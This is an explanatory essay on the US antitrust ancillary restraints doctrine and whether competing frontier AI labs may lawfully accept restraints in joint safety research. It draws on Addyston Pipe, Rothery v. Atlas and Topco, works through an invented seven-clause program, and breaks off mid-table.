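# The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine and Joint AI Safety Research by Competing Labs

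## The legal question and an example program to test

The ancillary restraints doctrine is a rule of United States antitrust law about the restrictions that competitors accept when they work together. The law condemns most agreements between rivals not to compete, but rivals who collaborate usually need some limits on one another. For example, two drug companies that run a trial together will each want a promise that the other won't take the shared data and leave. If such a limit is subordinate to a lawful collaboration and reasonably necessary to make it work, it is an ancillary restraint, and courts treat it more leniently. An agreement not to compete that serves no other joint activity is a naked restraint and is very hard to defend. The distinction goes back to Addyston Pipe, an 1898 case about a cartel of iron pipe makers.

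Where that line falls matters to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers and researchers, but some of them also want to test each other's models or warn each other about dangerous behavior. A contract for that work would restrict the participating labs in some way, such as when they can publish, what they can do with a rival's unreleased model, whom they can recruit, or even when they can put a product on sale. Each of these terms is a restraint in the legal sense because it limits how a firm may compete, and the labs' good intentions would not settle whether it is legal.

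### How courts judge an agreement between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Courts long ago narrowed this to unreasonable restraints, because any contract restricts someone and a literal reading would outlaw ordinary commerce.

Section 1 also covers only agreements, so it doesn't reach a lab that decides on its own to delay a model. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, uses OpenAI's charter to show how easily a firm could move from acting alone to making an agreement. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A bare promise to stop competing might count as unilateral. But the other project presumably has to accept the assistance,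 and at that point there may be an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

Once there is an agreement, the outcome depends heavily on how much justification the court will consider. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of their effects or inquiry into their reasons. The usual examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) gives a less obvious example. Two of the only three makers of carburetors agree that one will supply cars of even-numbered model years and the other cars of odd-numbered years. The deal saves them real money on design and tooling, but the agencies would probably still call it per se illegal, because the companies have combined nothing and have merely agreed not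 to compete with each other.

Most other agreements get the rule of reason, a fuller inquiry into whether the restraint harms competition and whether its benefits to competition justify it. In NCAA v. Alston (2021), a case about what colleges may offer their athletes, the Supreme Court described this inquiry as a burden that moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff has to prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect. It can do so directly, for instance by showing that prices rose, or indirectly, by showing that the defendants have market power.
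2. The defendant then has to show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could reasonably have achieved the same benefit through less anticompetitive means.

Another of the agencies' examples shows why this requires a factual inquiry. Twenty-five small and mid-size banks start a cash-machine network and forbid one another to join any other network, so that the venture has enough business to get started. Ten years later, the network has 900 member banks and 60% of the area's cash machines, and fees are rising. The exclusivity rule hasn't changed, but it may now harm competition.

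Federal appeals courts disagree about whether there is a fourth step, in which the judge weighs the proven harm against the proven benefit. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that favors vigorous enforcement, argues that there is. It concedes that courts reached this step in only about 3% of rule-of-reason cases between 1977 and 2009. But it expects the step to matter more for collaborations between competitors, where a restraint can do both real harm and real good. A joint safety program could easily do both.

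The quick look is a shortened rule of reason that falls between the per se rule and the full rule of reason. The court presumes that an obviously suspect restraint is harmful until the defendant justifies it. In 1986, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold patients' x-rays from insurers. It did so without a detailed study of the market because the dentists had no competitive justification to offer. The Court warned in California Dental (1999) that its categories are "less fixed" than the labels make them appear.

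Judges use the ancillary restraints doctrine to choose among the modes of analysis. A promise that would be per se illegal on its own falls under the rule of reason if it is ancillary to a real joint venture. In antitrust, a joint venture is any collaboration in which separate firms pool resources for a common activity, whether or not they form a company. Under the rule of reason, the defendants can try to justify the promise, but the court can still find it unlawful.

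How much they must prove to earn that chance is in dispute. The American Antitrust Institute treats ancillarity as a defense that the collaborators must prove with evidence. It would also apply only a quick look to any ancillary restraint that would otherwise be per se illegal, which would put the burden on the defendants from the start. This is an advocate's reading, and the institute itself complains that numerous courts have accepted a restraint as ancillary on a motion to dismiss, before anyone has produced evidence. A lab might end a lawsuit in its first months under those courts' approach, but would have to go through discovery under the institute's.

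### The two-part test and the missing guidelines

The agencies included the doctrine in their 2000 guidelines without using its name. Under the guidelines, they apply the rule of reason to a restraint that might otherwise be per se illegal if it is "reasonably related to" an efficiency-enhancing integration of economic activity and "reasonably necessary" to achieve its procompetitive benefits.

The carburetor makers lacked integration, which requires participants to combine significant capital, technology or other complementary assets to do something they could not do separately. A program in which sixty researchers work together on pooled money looks like integration, while a mere agreement on release dates among four chief executives does not, whatever they call it.

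The restraint must also relate to what the firms have combined. Otherwise, a cartel could protect itself by attaching its agreement to an unrelated lawful deal, as the leading antitrust treatise points out in a passage that the American Antitrust Institute quotes.

A restraint need not be essential to be "reasonably necessary." It fails the test if the participants could have achieved comparable benefits by practical, significantly less restrictive means, but the agencies promised not to search for alternatives that would work only in theory. A common argument for necessity is that the restraint prevents free riding, in which a member benefits from the joint effort without contributing to it and so weakens everyone's incentive to contribute. Whether a restraint is necessary can also change with time and circumstances. For example, a new venture may need a restriction to get started but no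 longer need it once established.

The word "procompetitive" is awkward for a safety program. The agencies had in mind products that are cheaper, better or quicker to reach the market, and they regarded any claim that competition itself is unreasonable as insufficient as a matter of law. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wrote that *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) arguably rules out offsetting competitive harm with other kinds of benefits. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. Labs would therefore probably do better to argue that joint testing produces more reliable models, which customers value, than to argue that the public is safer when labs compete less, even though the same research program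 might support both arguments.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because, they said, the guidelines predated a quarter-century of case law, relied on outdated policy statements, and did not address technologies such as artificial intelligence (U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, 2024). They told businesses to consult the statutes and the cases instead. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines, and they later extended the comment deadline to May 21 (U.S. Department of Justice, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). They had not issued a replacement by early December 2026.

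This had a limited effect on the two-part test itself, because the doctrine comes from the courts, and the guidelines never bound them. Firms did lose some predictability, including two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration except in extraordinary circumstances. One covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The other covered research, provided that at least three independent rival efforts had the necessary assets and incentives. A program of four frontier labs might well have fallen outside both, and neither zone ever protected an agreement that was per se illegal.

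Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wants guidelines back and blamed their withdrawal on "spite and resentment" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*. Groups disagree about what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity work, while the American Antitrust Institute asked the agencies to drop safe harbors altogether. Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a special exemption for AI but saw value in guidance. Several of them mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a specific proposal before the firms carry it out. In September, a senior US official had said that enforcers needed to hear more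 about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Who can sue, and what is at stake

Even friendly federal agencies could not make a joint program legally safe, because others can sue too. The Justice Department can bring civil suits and prosecutes hard-core cartels as crimes, with prison terms for individuals. The Federal Trade Commission can bring its own civil cases. State attorneys general can sue without federal approval. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court allowed a bipartisan group of state attorneys general to proceed against RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software, and three landlords, while the Justice Department was settling with another landlord in its own case.

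Private plaintiffs can also sue. Anyone whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation can recover three times the damage plus legal fees, and customers with small individual losses can combine them in a class action. If an illegal agreement overcharged ten million subscribers by $5 each, the tripled damages would be $150 million before fees, and any one defendant could be liable for all of it. AI companies face a real risk of such claims. Scripps News's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

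Congress has reduced these risks for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures, and a venture that notifies the agencies in time faces only actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, since the statute covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the protection does not extend to agreements that restrict output, so a promise to hold back a model would probably fall outside it.

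### What the labs have done together

The labs' main standing body for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Its members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). They support independent research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement to share information between the firms. Few details of how the sharing works are public. Such an intermediary can spread good practice without asking its members to give up much, so it raises few of the harder antitrust questions.

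OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025 and evaluated each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead raises the possibility that they feared regulatory scrutiny, but companies also have a commercial reason to keep unreleased products from competitors. The limit matters for safety because testing a released model can't prevent the harm that its release has already made possible.

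By 2026 the companies' requests had become much more ambitious. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown of development, according to Law360's October article *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging," and Ferguson had already questioned whether companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption are sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

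Felstead lists several kinds of collaboration that fall between a one-off test of released models and an industry-wide slowdown, including shared reports of safety incidents, pooled computing power and jointly built models for testing. The ancillary restraints doctrine is most useful for such projects, because they involve real joint work and would need rules.

### The example program

The following program is invented. Four frontier labs agree to do safety research together for three years. They pool money and 60 researchers, whom they second to the program, meaning that the researchers work for it while remaining employees of their own labs. Outside the program, the four go on developing and selling their own models in competition with one another. Their agreement has seven clauses:

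- **Clause A:** The program sets its own research agenda and the fees it charges.
- **Clause B:** Members may not publish joint findings for 90 days.
- **Clause C:** Members may use shared model access and materials only for safety work.
- **Clause D:** Members may not do separate research in the same field.
- **Clause E:** Members may not solicit one another's seconded staff during the program or for 12 months after it ends.
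- **Clause F:** Members may not advertise their safety records against one another.
- **Clause G:** If a model fails a joint test, its developer must hold it back until the other members agree to its release.

Clause A covers the joint venture's core activity. Clauses B and C restrict what members do with findings and access that they would not have without it. The labs could say that 90 days gives them time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, and that no lab will open an unreleased model to a rival that might use it to improve a competing product. Both explanations sound sensible, but a skeptic would ask whether every finding needs the delay, and who decides what counts as "safety work" when the same technique makes a model both safer and more useful.

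Clause D requires the members to give up research in the field that they could do alone. Their best argument for it is that it prevents free riding, since a lab might otherwise give the program its second-best ideas and keep its best ones for itself. But a central question in the agencies' 2000 guidelines is whether a research agreement leads firms to reduce or slow their research, including their independent work, and clause D ends independent work in the field entirely. It also removes a check on the program, because if the joint team is on the wrong track, no member will be running the experiment that would reveal it.

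Clause E restrains competition for researchers. A lab that lends its best researchers to a project staffed by three competitors has reason to worry that those competitors will hire them, and without some protection it might send weaker ones. But the clause also deprives the researchers of potential job offers at a time when labs are paying a great deal for their skills, and they may have had no say in the agreement.

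The last two clauses affect the products members sell outside the program. Clause F might stop a lab from using another member's candid test results in its advertising. If labs did that, members would soon stop being candid. But the clause would also deprive customers of comparisons they may want, and the agencies had warned that joint promotion could harm competition by reducing comparative advertising.

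Clause G gives three companies a say over when a fourth may sell its product. A safety researcher might value this clause most, but an antitrust lawyer would flag it as a problem. Felstead writes that a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but also that a court could readily see it as a restriction of output. The clause as drafted is also weak because the model can't be released without the other companies' consent, which they can withhold even after the developer has fixed the problem.

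A court would want facts that the example leaves open, such as the members' combined market share and how many capable labs remain outside. The three-year term would help the members a little, because the agencies thought participants in a shorter collaboration were more likely to keep competing, and generally took ten years as the point at which a collaboration starts to resemble a merger. But the members could not count on having the program judged as a whole. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies could examine any single agreement within a collaboration, and they assessed several together only when the benefits or harms were too intertwined to separate. The labs can drop clause F and keep the research, and if a court agrees, clause F needs its own justification, however valuable the research is.

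## Addyston Pipe, 1898: the origin of the distinction

The rule that a restriction must be justified by some joint work comes from *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), in which the defendants had no joint work. They were six companies in Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama that made cast-iron pipe and sold it mainly to cities and utilities. Cities bought the pipe through public bidding, and in December 1894 the six companies finished forming an association to stop competing for these contracts. The federal government sued and lost at trial, but won on appeal in the Sixth Circuit. Judge William Howard Taft, later president and then chief justice, wrote the opinion.

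### How the pipe makers rigged bids

The association controlled its members' sales in 36 states and territories, which it called "pay territory." In the rest of the country, mostly the East, they could sell as they liked. It also reserved certain cities for particular members, such as Atlanta for the Anniston company and New Orleans for the Chattanooga company. When a reserved city asked for bids, the other members submitted higher ones to make the competition look real.

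For the remaining jobs, the members first tried a fixed charge of $1 to $4 a ton, which the seller paid into a common fund. This didn't raise prices as much as they had hoped. From June 1895, a board set the price that the customer would pay, and the members bid against one another in secret for the right to the job. The member offering the largest "bonus" won, and the association later divided the bonuses among its members, so the companies were competing over the bonus rather than the customer's price.

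In February 1896, for example, the St. Louis water department asked for bids on 2,800 tons of pipe. The association had reserved the city for the Howard-Harrison company of Alabama, and it set the price at $24 a ton and the bonus at $6.50. Howard-Harrison's vice president asked any other members that bid to quote at least $27, and added that it would "be necessary to have two outside bidders." Two members submitted higher bids, at $24.37 and $24.57, and Howard-Harrison won at $24. The Chattanooga company could have delivered the same pipe at a profit for $17 or $18, so the city paid about $17,000 to $20,000 too much on a $67,200 contract.

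The government knew all this because the association's stenographer had given it copies of the association's minutes and letters. The companies put much effort into showing that he had done it for money, but offered no evidence that the copies were inaccurate.

### Why reasonable prices were no defense

The companies argued that their prices were fair and that, without the association, "ruinous competition" would have driven prices far too low. They also argued that, because they had only 30% of the country's capacity, competition from other pipe makers would stop them from overcharging.

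Taft rejected this on the facts. Pipe was expensive to ship, and the big eastern foundries had to pay $2 to $6 a ton more than the members to reach most of pay territory. Several of the other mills in pay territory were too remote to matter, and one had the same president as Howard-Harrison. Taft concluded that the members controlled two-thirds of the output in pay territory and could raise prices until eastern pipe became competitive. The Chattanooga company could have delivered pipe to Atlanta for $17 to $18 a ton, including a reasonable profit, but the association forbade it to bid less than $24.25. The company had complained in a letter that prices in St. Louis and Atlanta were "entirely out of all reason." The defendants offered statements from satisfied buyers, but these all followed the same model and gave no cost figures.

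Taft also held that the defense would have failed even if the prices had been fair. If an agreement's only object is to limit competition, a judge can evaluate it only by relying on a personal opinion about how much competition is good for the public. Taft wrote that judges who had tried to decide such cases had "set sail on a sea of doubt." One English court had allowed three trunk makers to divide England into three districts because outsiders could still enter each one. Taft thought that this reasoning would excuse any local monopoly, and that the public could suffer badly while new competitors slowly appeared. For him, it was enough that the pipe agreement gave its members the power to charge unreasonable prices, whether or not they used it.

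Taft presented this as the established common law, the rules judges had built up before the Sherman Act. But the precedents were mixed, and he had to reject several decisions from England, Canada and the United States that had upheld agreements much like the pipe makers'.

Taft's objection would apply to frontier labs whose only agreement was to slow down because a race between them was dangerous. They would be asking a judge to decide how much competition is too much, which Taft said courts should not do.

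### Taft's test for a lawful restraint

The common law had long accepted some promises not to compete because they made useful deals possible. In the leading early case, from 1711, the seller of a bakehouse had promised not to compete with the buyer. Without such a promise, the seller could open another bakery next door and take the customers back, so no sensible buyer would pay the full value of the business.

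The Sixth Circuit drew a general test from cases like this. It can be set out in three steps:

1. Find the main contract and check that it is lawful. It might be the sale of a business, a partnership or a job. If the parties' only object is to restrain competition, the inquiry ends here and the agreement is void.
2. Ask whether the restraint is ancillary to that contract. It must protect one party's enjoyment of what the contract legitimately provides, or prevent the other party from making unjust use of it.
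3. Compare the restraint with the need for protection. If it is wider than necessary, it is void, because the excess burdens one party without helping the other and tends toward monopoly.

The first step makes the third one possible. As Taft put it, "the main purpose of the contract suggests the measure of protection needed." A judge can estimate how far a baker's customers will walk for bread, and so how large an area the baker's promise should cover. The pipe makers' agreement offered no comparable measure. The test can also allow a broad restraint. Taft noted that courts had upheld some promises with no geographical limit, where the buyer reasonably needed that much protection.

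Before 1890, courts simply refused to enforce promises that unreasonably restrained trade. The Sherman Act made such promises unlawful where they affected interstate trade.

### Five kinds of valid promise and the example program

Taft listed five kinds of promise that courts generally upheld if they were no wider than necessary. He added that there might be others. Some resemble clauses of the example program:

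1. **The seller of a business promises not to compete with the buyer.** The program has no equivalent, because no lab is selling a business.
2. **A partner who leaves a firm promises not to compete with it.** The program has no equivalent here either, though its members might want one if a lab could leave early and take the joint work with it.
3. **A current partner promises not to compete with the firm or otherwise interfere with its business.** Clause D, which bars separate research in the same field, is the closest match. Clause B, the 90-day publication embargo, could also fit if early publication would damage the joint work.
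4. **The buyer of property promises not to use it against the business that the seller keeps.** Clause C, which limits shared model access and materials to safety work, is similar.
5. **An employee promises not to compete with the employer after leaving.** Clause E, the ban on soliciting seconded staff, looks similar but differs in an important way.

Clause C has the strongest support in Taft's reasoning. He wrote that when a seller hands over property that the buyer could use to set up a rival business, the buyer's promise not to do so only protects the seller from competition that the sale would create, and doesn't reduce competition. A lab that opens an unreleased model to three rivals is in much the same position. The rivals had no access before the program, so a ban on using that access to improve their own products doesn't take away anything they already had.

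That argument holds only if the clause is limited to what the labs share. Suppose one lab had been using a training technique for a year before it found the same technique in a rival's model. If clause C then stopped it from using the technique in its own products, the clause would remove competition that existed before the program.

Clause D is harder to match. Taft approved of limits on partners' outside business when the aim was "securing their entire effort in the common enterprise." But the four labs, unlike partners in an ordinary firm, would still be running separate businesses, and each would be giving up research that might improve its own products.

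The labs might get more help from another of Taft's examples, in which a railroad promised a sleeping-car company that no other company would run sleeping cars on its line. Taft accepted this partly because the promise secured the investment that the service needed, and the labs could make the same argument about their money and researchers. But he also thought that hauling and scheduling two companies' cars on the same trains would be an intolerable burden for a railroad. Safety research has no such constraint, because two teams can study the same problem at once. A judge who followed Taft might therefore accept that clause D serves the program but still find it too broad.

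The employee in Taft's list makes a promise to an employer who has taught him the secrets of the business, whereas in clause E four employers make promises to one another. The worry is similar, since Taft said that employers would be reluctant to train able assistants who could then set up as rivals. But the labs could not just rely on his list and would have to show that clause E satisfies the general test.

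Clauses F and G match nothing on the list. They restrict how members advertise and release their own models, which the labs would develop and sell even without the program. Clause A is a different kind of term because it governs the program's own work and contains no promise to stay out of anyone's market.

### When the main contract is part of a plan to monopolize

A restraint can be illegal even when it accompanies a genuine sale of a business or a genuine partnership. Taft noted that courts had recently struck down such deals when they were part of a plan to bring a whole trade under one management and establish a monopoly. In such a case, he wrote, the restraint becomes the main purpose and the sale or partnership becomes ancillary to it. To condemn a deal of this kind, he required proof of an actual intent to monopolize, not just a tendency to restrain competition.

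One of the decisions Taft criticized shows the difference. A Milwaukee warehouse owner leased out his warehouse and promised not to buy or store wheat in the city. Taft thought that promise alone might well have been a reasonable protection for the tenant. But many of the city's warehouse owners had signed similar leases with the same united group of grain dealers, who wanted control of the local wheat market, so Taft thought the Wisconsin court was wrong to uphold the arrangement.

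The same problem could arise for the example program even if each clause seemed reasonable. Suppose large customers began insisting on models that had passed the joint tests, and the four members agreed to keep a fifth lab out so that it could not qualify. The use limits and exclusivity would then help shut out a competitor. A plaintiff would look for evidence of that intent in the labs' internal messages, much as the government used the pipe makers' letters.

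### What the Supreme Court decided in 1899

The pipe makers appealed and lost again on nearly every point in *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States* (1899), but the Supreme Court did not adopt Taft's test. Most of Justice Rufus Peckham's opinion is about whether Congress could regulate private contracts at all, and whether this agreement concerned interstate trade or only manufacturing. A few years earlier, the Court had refused to apply the Sherman Act to a sugar monopoly because the case concerned manufacturing. It distinguished the pipe case because the members had fixed the terms for selling and delivering pipe across state lines.

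The Court also left open whether reasonable prices could ever be a defense. It quoted Taft's findings at length, agreed that the prices had been unreasonable, and said it therefore did not need to consider the question further. Peckham distinguished contracts that restrain interstate trade directly from those that do so "as a mere incident to other and innocent purposes." He used this distinction to describe the power of Congress, whereas Taft used a similar one to test individual promises.

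Finally, the Court narrowed the injunction to cover only interstate trade. Under federal law, the two Alabama members could still agree on what to charge an Alabama city. That exception would be of little use to AI companies that sell their models nationwide.

The ancillary restraints test began as the reasoning of one appeals court, and it matters today because later courts adopted it. One of them restated it in Rothery v. Atlas (1986), with more attention to free riding, the fit between the restraint and the venture, and market share.

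### Whether safety research can be the main contract

Taft's examples of lawful main contracts were all commercial. He described partners, for instance, as combining their capital and energy "to carry on a successful business." The example program charges fees, but a similar program might give away all its tests and findings. Its members would then have to persuade a court that a project with nothing to sell can still be a main contract that restraints may lawfully protect.

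They would have a good argument that research is itself productive output. If sixty researchers from four labs develop a test that reveals when a model is deceiving its users, they have made something useful that each lab can apply to improve the models it sells. As Felstead points out, individual labs have blind spots, so the group may also find problems that one lab would miss. He quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in Polk Bros. v. Forest City (1985) that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts," wording that does not require the joint effort to end in a sale.

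Congress has also treated research as a sufficient purpose for a joint venture. Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* describes that law as Congress's first statement on the status of joint research ventures. The law, now the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, defines a joint venture to include activities by two or more persons for the purpose of "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study." This definition would make it difficult to argue that research has no legitimate purpose until someone sells the results, though it doesn't show that any particular restraint is necessary.

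The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, takes a similar view. It told the agencies that research ventures and coordinated safety testing are often procompetitive and should ordinarily be judged under the rule of reason. It was asking for a change in policy, so its comment is better evidence of what the agencies might do than of what a court would hold.

The opposing argument is that a safety program may have no independent purpose if its chief effect is to limit its members' products. Staff, meetings and paperwork would not prove that it has one. The pipe association had by-laws, a pricing board and an auditor who sent out accounts twice a month, but all of them served the restraint. Courts also have reason to distrust the word "safety." An expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce recalled a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of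 safety justifications."

One way to check whether an agreement has a purpose independent of its restraints is to imagine it without them. Without the reserved cities and rigged bids, the pipe association would have had nothing to do. If the labs removed clause G, their researchers could still test models, and all four labs could still learn from the results.

The answer is less clear for a program that tests models mainly to decide which ones its members will hold back. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal agreement of this kind could be per se illegal as a naked restriction of output. A court could still see even excellent tests as a means of carrying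 out the pause, just as the auditor's accounts were a means of running the cartel.

The labs' best reply would be that the scheme also calls for someone to investigate the danger and put safeguards in place during the pause. If they pooled staff and money for that work, they could present it as the main purpose and the pause as a restraint that serves it. They would still need to explain why addressing the danger requires the other labs to stop work on their own models.

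The example program has a better claim to a lawful main purpose, because its research would be worth doing even if every member were free to release its models. But if the labs show that the research can succeed without a release hold, they will find it harder to show that it needs the one in clause G.

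## Rothery v. Atlas, 1986: free riding, fit and market share

Taft said that a restraint could be no wider than the main contract required. Almost ninety years later, in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.* (1986), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied that idea to a dispute between a moving company and its agents. Judge Robert Bork upheld a rule that stopped the agents from competing with the company while they used its equipment and services. He reasoned that the rule prevented free riding and that the company was too small to harm the market. Frontier labs could make the same argument about free riding, but they would struggle to argue that they are too small to harm the market.

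### The van line and its agents

Atlas was the sixth-largest van line in the United States. It moved household goods between states through 490 agents, most of them independent local moving companies. The agents found customers and did the packing, loading and hauling. Atlas set the rates, chose the routes, found return loads so trucks didn't drive home empty, trained drivers, insured shipments and advertised nationally.

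Some agents also had their own federal authority to move goods between states, so they could compete with Atlas as well as work for it. For years this hardly mattered, because the authority was hard to get and regulators made these agents charge the same rates as their van line. Deregulation began in 1979, and by 1981 agents could get the authority easily and undercut Atlas on price. An agent could attract a customer with Atlas's name, send a driver Atlas had trained, and pay Atlas nothing. Atlas might even have to pay if something went wrong, because a van line was strictly liable for agents who appeared to be acting for it.

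In February 1982, Atlas announced that it would drop any agent that continued to do interstate business on its own account. An agent could keep that business only by moving it to a separate company with a new name, and the new company could not use the facilities or services of Atlas or its other agents. Eight current and former agents sued, arguing that the policy was a group boycott (a collective refusal to deal) and illegal per se.

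Atlas replied that there was no agreement to judge, because its own board had adopted the policy and a company cannot conspire with itself. Bork held that the policy was an agreement between competitors, so Section 1 applied. The agents with interstate authority were Atlas's competitors, the others could now easily become competitors, and every company that stayed in the network had accepted limits on competing. Six of Atlas's eleven directors also represented agents.

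That did not make it illegal per se. Bork pointed out that if every collective refusal to deal were illegal, the partners in a law firm could not turn down a job applicant. He also noted that nobody objects when a firm's partners set its fees together, although in 1975 the Supreme Court condemned a minimum fee schedule for a whole state's lawyers. Unlike the state's lawyers, the partners have combined their work. Atlas and its agents had combined theirs by contract, and he saw no economic difference between their network and a complicated partnership.

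### How free riding weakens a joint venture

Atlas was paying for services that partly benefited its competitors. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a training course costs Atlas $1,000 and adds $1,500 to what a driver's work earns. If the driver spends half his time on the agent's own jobs, Atlas gets only $750 of that and has good reason to cancel the course, even though the training is still worth more than it costs.

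Free riding can therefore hurt customers as well as Atlas, because nobody supplies the better driver training that customers would have paid for. Bork thought that agents would also overuse services they got for free, and that in an extreme case the system could collapse. The policy made agents separate their own business from Atlas's resources, so Atlas could invest in the network and expect to be paid for it.

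Much of the evidence of free riding came from the agents themselves. They conceded that they benefited from Atlas's national image and listed the services it gave them, including dispatching, driver training, help settling claims, and sales meetings where they met national customers. They said they paid Atlas only for printed forms and for a service that settled accounts between agents.

Some of the benefits would have been hard to divide, though Atlas might have charged for everything else. A well-trained driver does better work on every job, no matter whose account it is on. An agent that met a customer at an Atlas sales meeting could later take that customer's business for itself. This matters for any venture that relies on a free-riding argument, because members that can easily measure what each one uses can charge for it instead of restricting competition.

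### Which part of a restraint is ancillary

Bork wrote that an ancillary restraint must be "subordinate and collateral to a separate, legitimate transaction." He meant that the restraint must make the main transaction work better. It must also be related to the particular efficiency the parties want. If a restraint is so broad that part of it suppresses competition without creating efficiency, that part is not ancillary.

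Atlas's policy fitted its purpose fairly closely. The agents' new companies could compete with Atlas for any customer, but had to use their own resources. If Atlas had also forbidden the agents' owners to invest in any other moving company, that ban would have done little to stop anyone from using Atlas's trucks or training for free. Under Bork's test, a court could treat that ban as a naked restraint and still uphold the rest of the policy.

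A footnote in the same opinion is harder to reconcile with this. The trial judge had thought it important that Atlas let agents keep their interstate business in separate companies, but Bork did not. He wrote that once it is clear that a restraint can only be meant to improve efficiency, its degree is "a matter of business rather than legal judgment." This troubled Judge Patricia Wald, who agreed with the result but wrote separately. She understood the breadth of a restraint to be part of deciding whether it was ancillary.

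Atlas's size helps explain the footnote. Bork was sure the company could not profit from restricting output, so he could assume it had chosen the policy to run its business better. A court could not assume the same about firms that together supply most of a market, and would have more reason to examine whether each part of their agreement serves a useful purpose.

### What remains of Topco

Bork still had to deal with *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), in which the Supreme Court had condemned a very similar arrangement. Topco was a cooperative of 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains in 33 states. It bought goods for its members and supplied a store brand that helped them compete with larger chains, which had their own brands. The members' shares of their local markets averaged about 6%. Each member could sell the Topco brand only in designated territories, which were usually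 exclusive. Topco argued that a store brand has little value if nearby competitors can sell it too. The Court held that the territories were illegal per se because competitors had agreed on them.

Bork concluded that three later Supreme Court decisions had "effectively overruled" this approach:

- In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Court refused to condemn per se a license that charged one price for music by many competing composers. It cited Taft's example of business partners, who also fix prices in a literal sense.
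- In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it considered the colleges' reasons for limiting televised football, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among rivals. It then found that the limits reduced output and were illegal.
- In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it would not presume harm when a buying cooperative expelled a member, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed.

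An appeals court cannot overrule the Supreme Court, however, and the Supreme Court has never formally overruled Topco. In 1990 it relied on Topco to condemn an agreement between two sellers of bar exam courses to stay out of each other's territory. Topco therefore still threatens competitors who simply divide a market, though it is much weaker authority against a restraint that serves a real joint venture. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) said in NCAA v. Alston that most joint venture restrictions fall under the rule of reason, and it cited Bork's opinion with approval, but not for what he said about Topco.

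The American Antitrust Institute still cites Topco for another proposition, that benefits in one market cannot excuse harm to different people in another. If this is right, labs could not use better products for customers to justify a restraint that harms researchers. But the point is less settled than the institute suggests. In Alston, the trial court weighed harm to college athletes against benefits to sports fans. The athletes did not object to this method, and the U.S. Supreme Court expressed no view on it.

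### The market-share step

Atlas may have wanted its policy for a legitimate reason, to stop free riding. It had little chance of profiting by using the policy to raise prices, because Atlas and its agents did only between 5.1% and 6% of the country's interstate household moving. Bork called doing fewer moves to push up prices "little short of suicidal," since other van lines would take the customers.

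If a group with 6% of a market cuts its output by a tenth, the market loses 0.6% of its supply, and the remaining firms can replace it by growing about 0.6%. If a group with 90% does the same, the market loses 9%, and the remaining firms have to grow by 90% to replace it. Prices are likely to rise until they do.

The agents claimed that the moving business was a "tight oligopoly," so Bork also measured its concentration. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100.

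Bork put the index at about 520. Under the Justice Department's merger guidelines at the time, a market below 1,000 was unconcentrated and one above 1,800 was highly concentrated. He seems to have left out United Van Lines, the third-largest firm, since the shares in his own footnote give about 651 with United and 520 without it. Either figure is well under 1,000, so the mistake did not affect the case.

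A market with four large AI labs would look very different. The shares in this calculation are illustrative:

| Firm | Market share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
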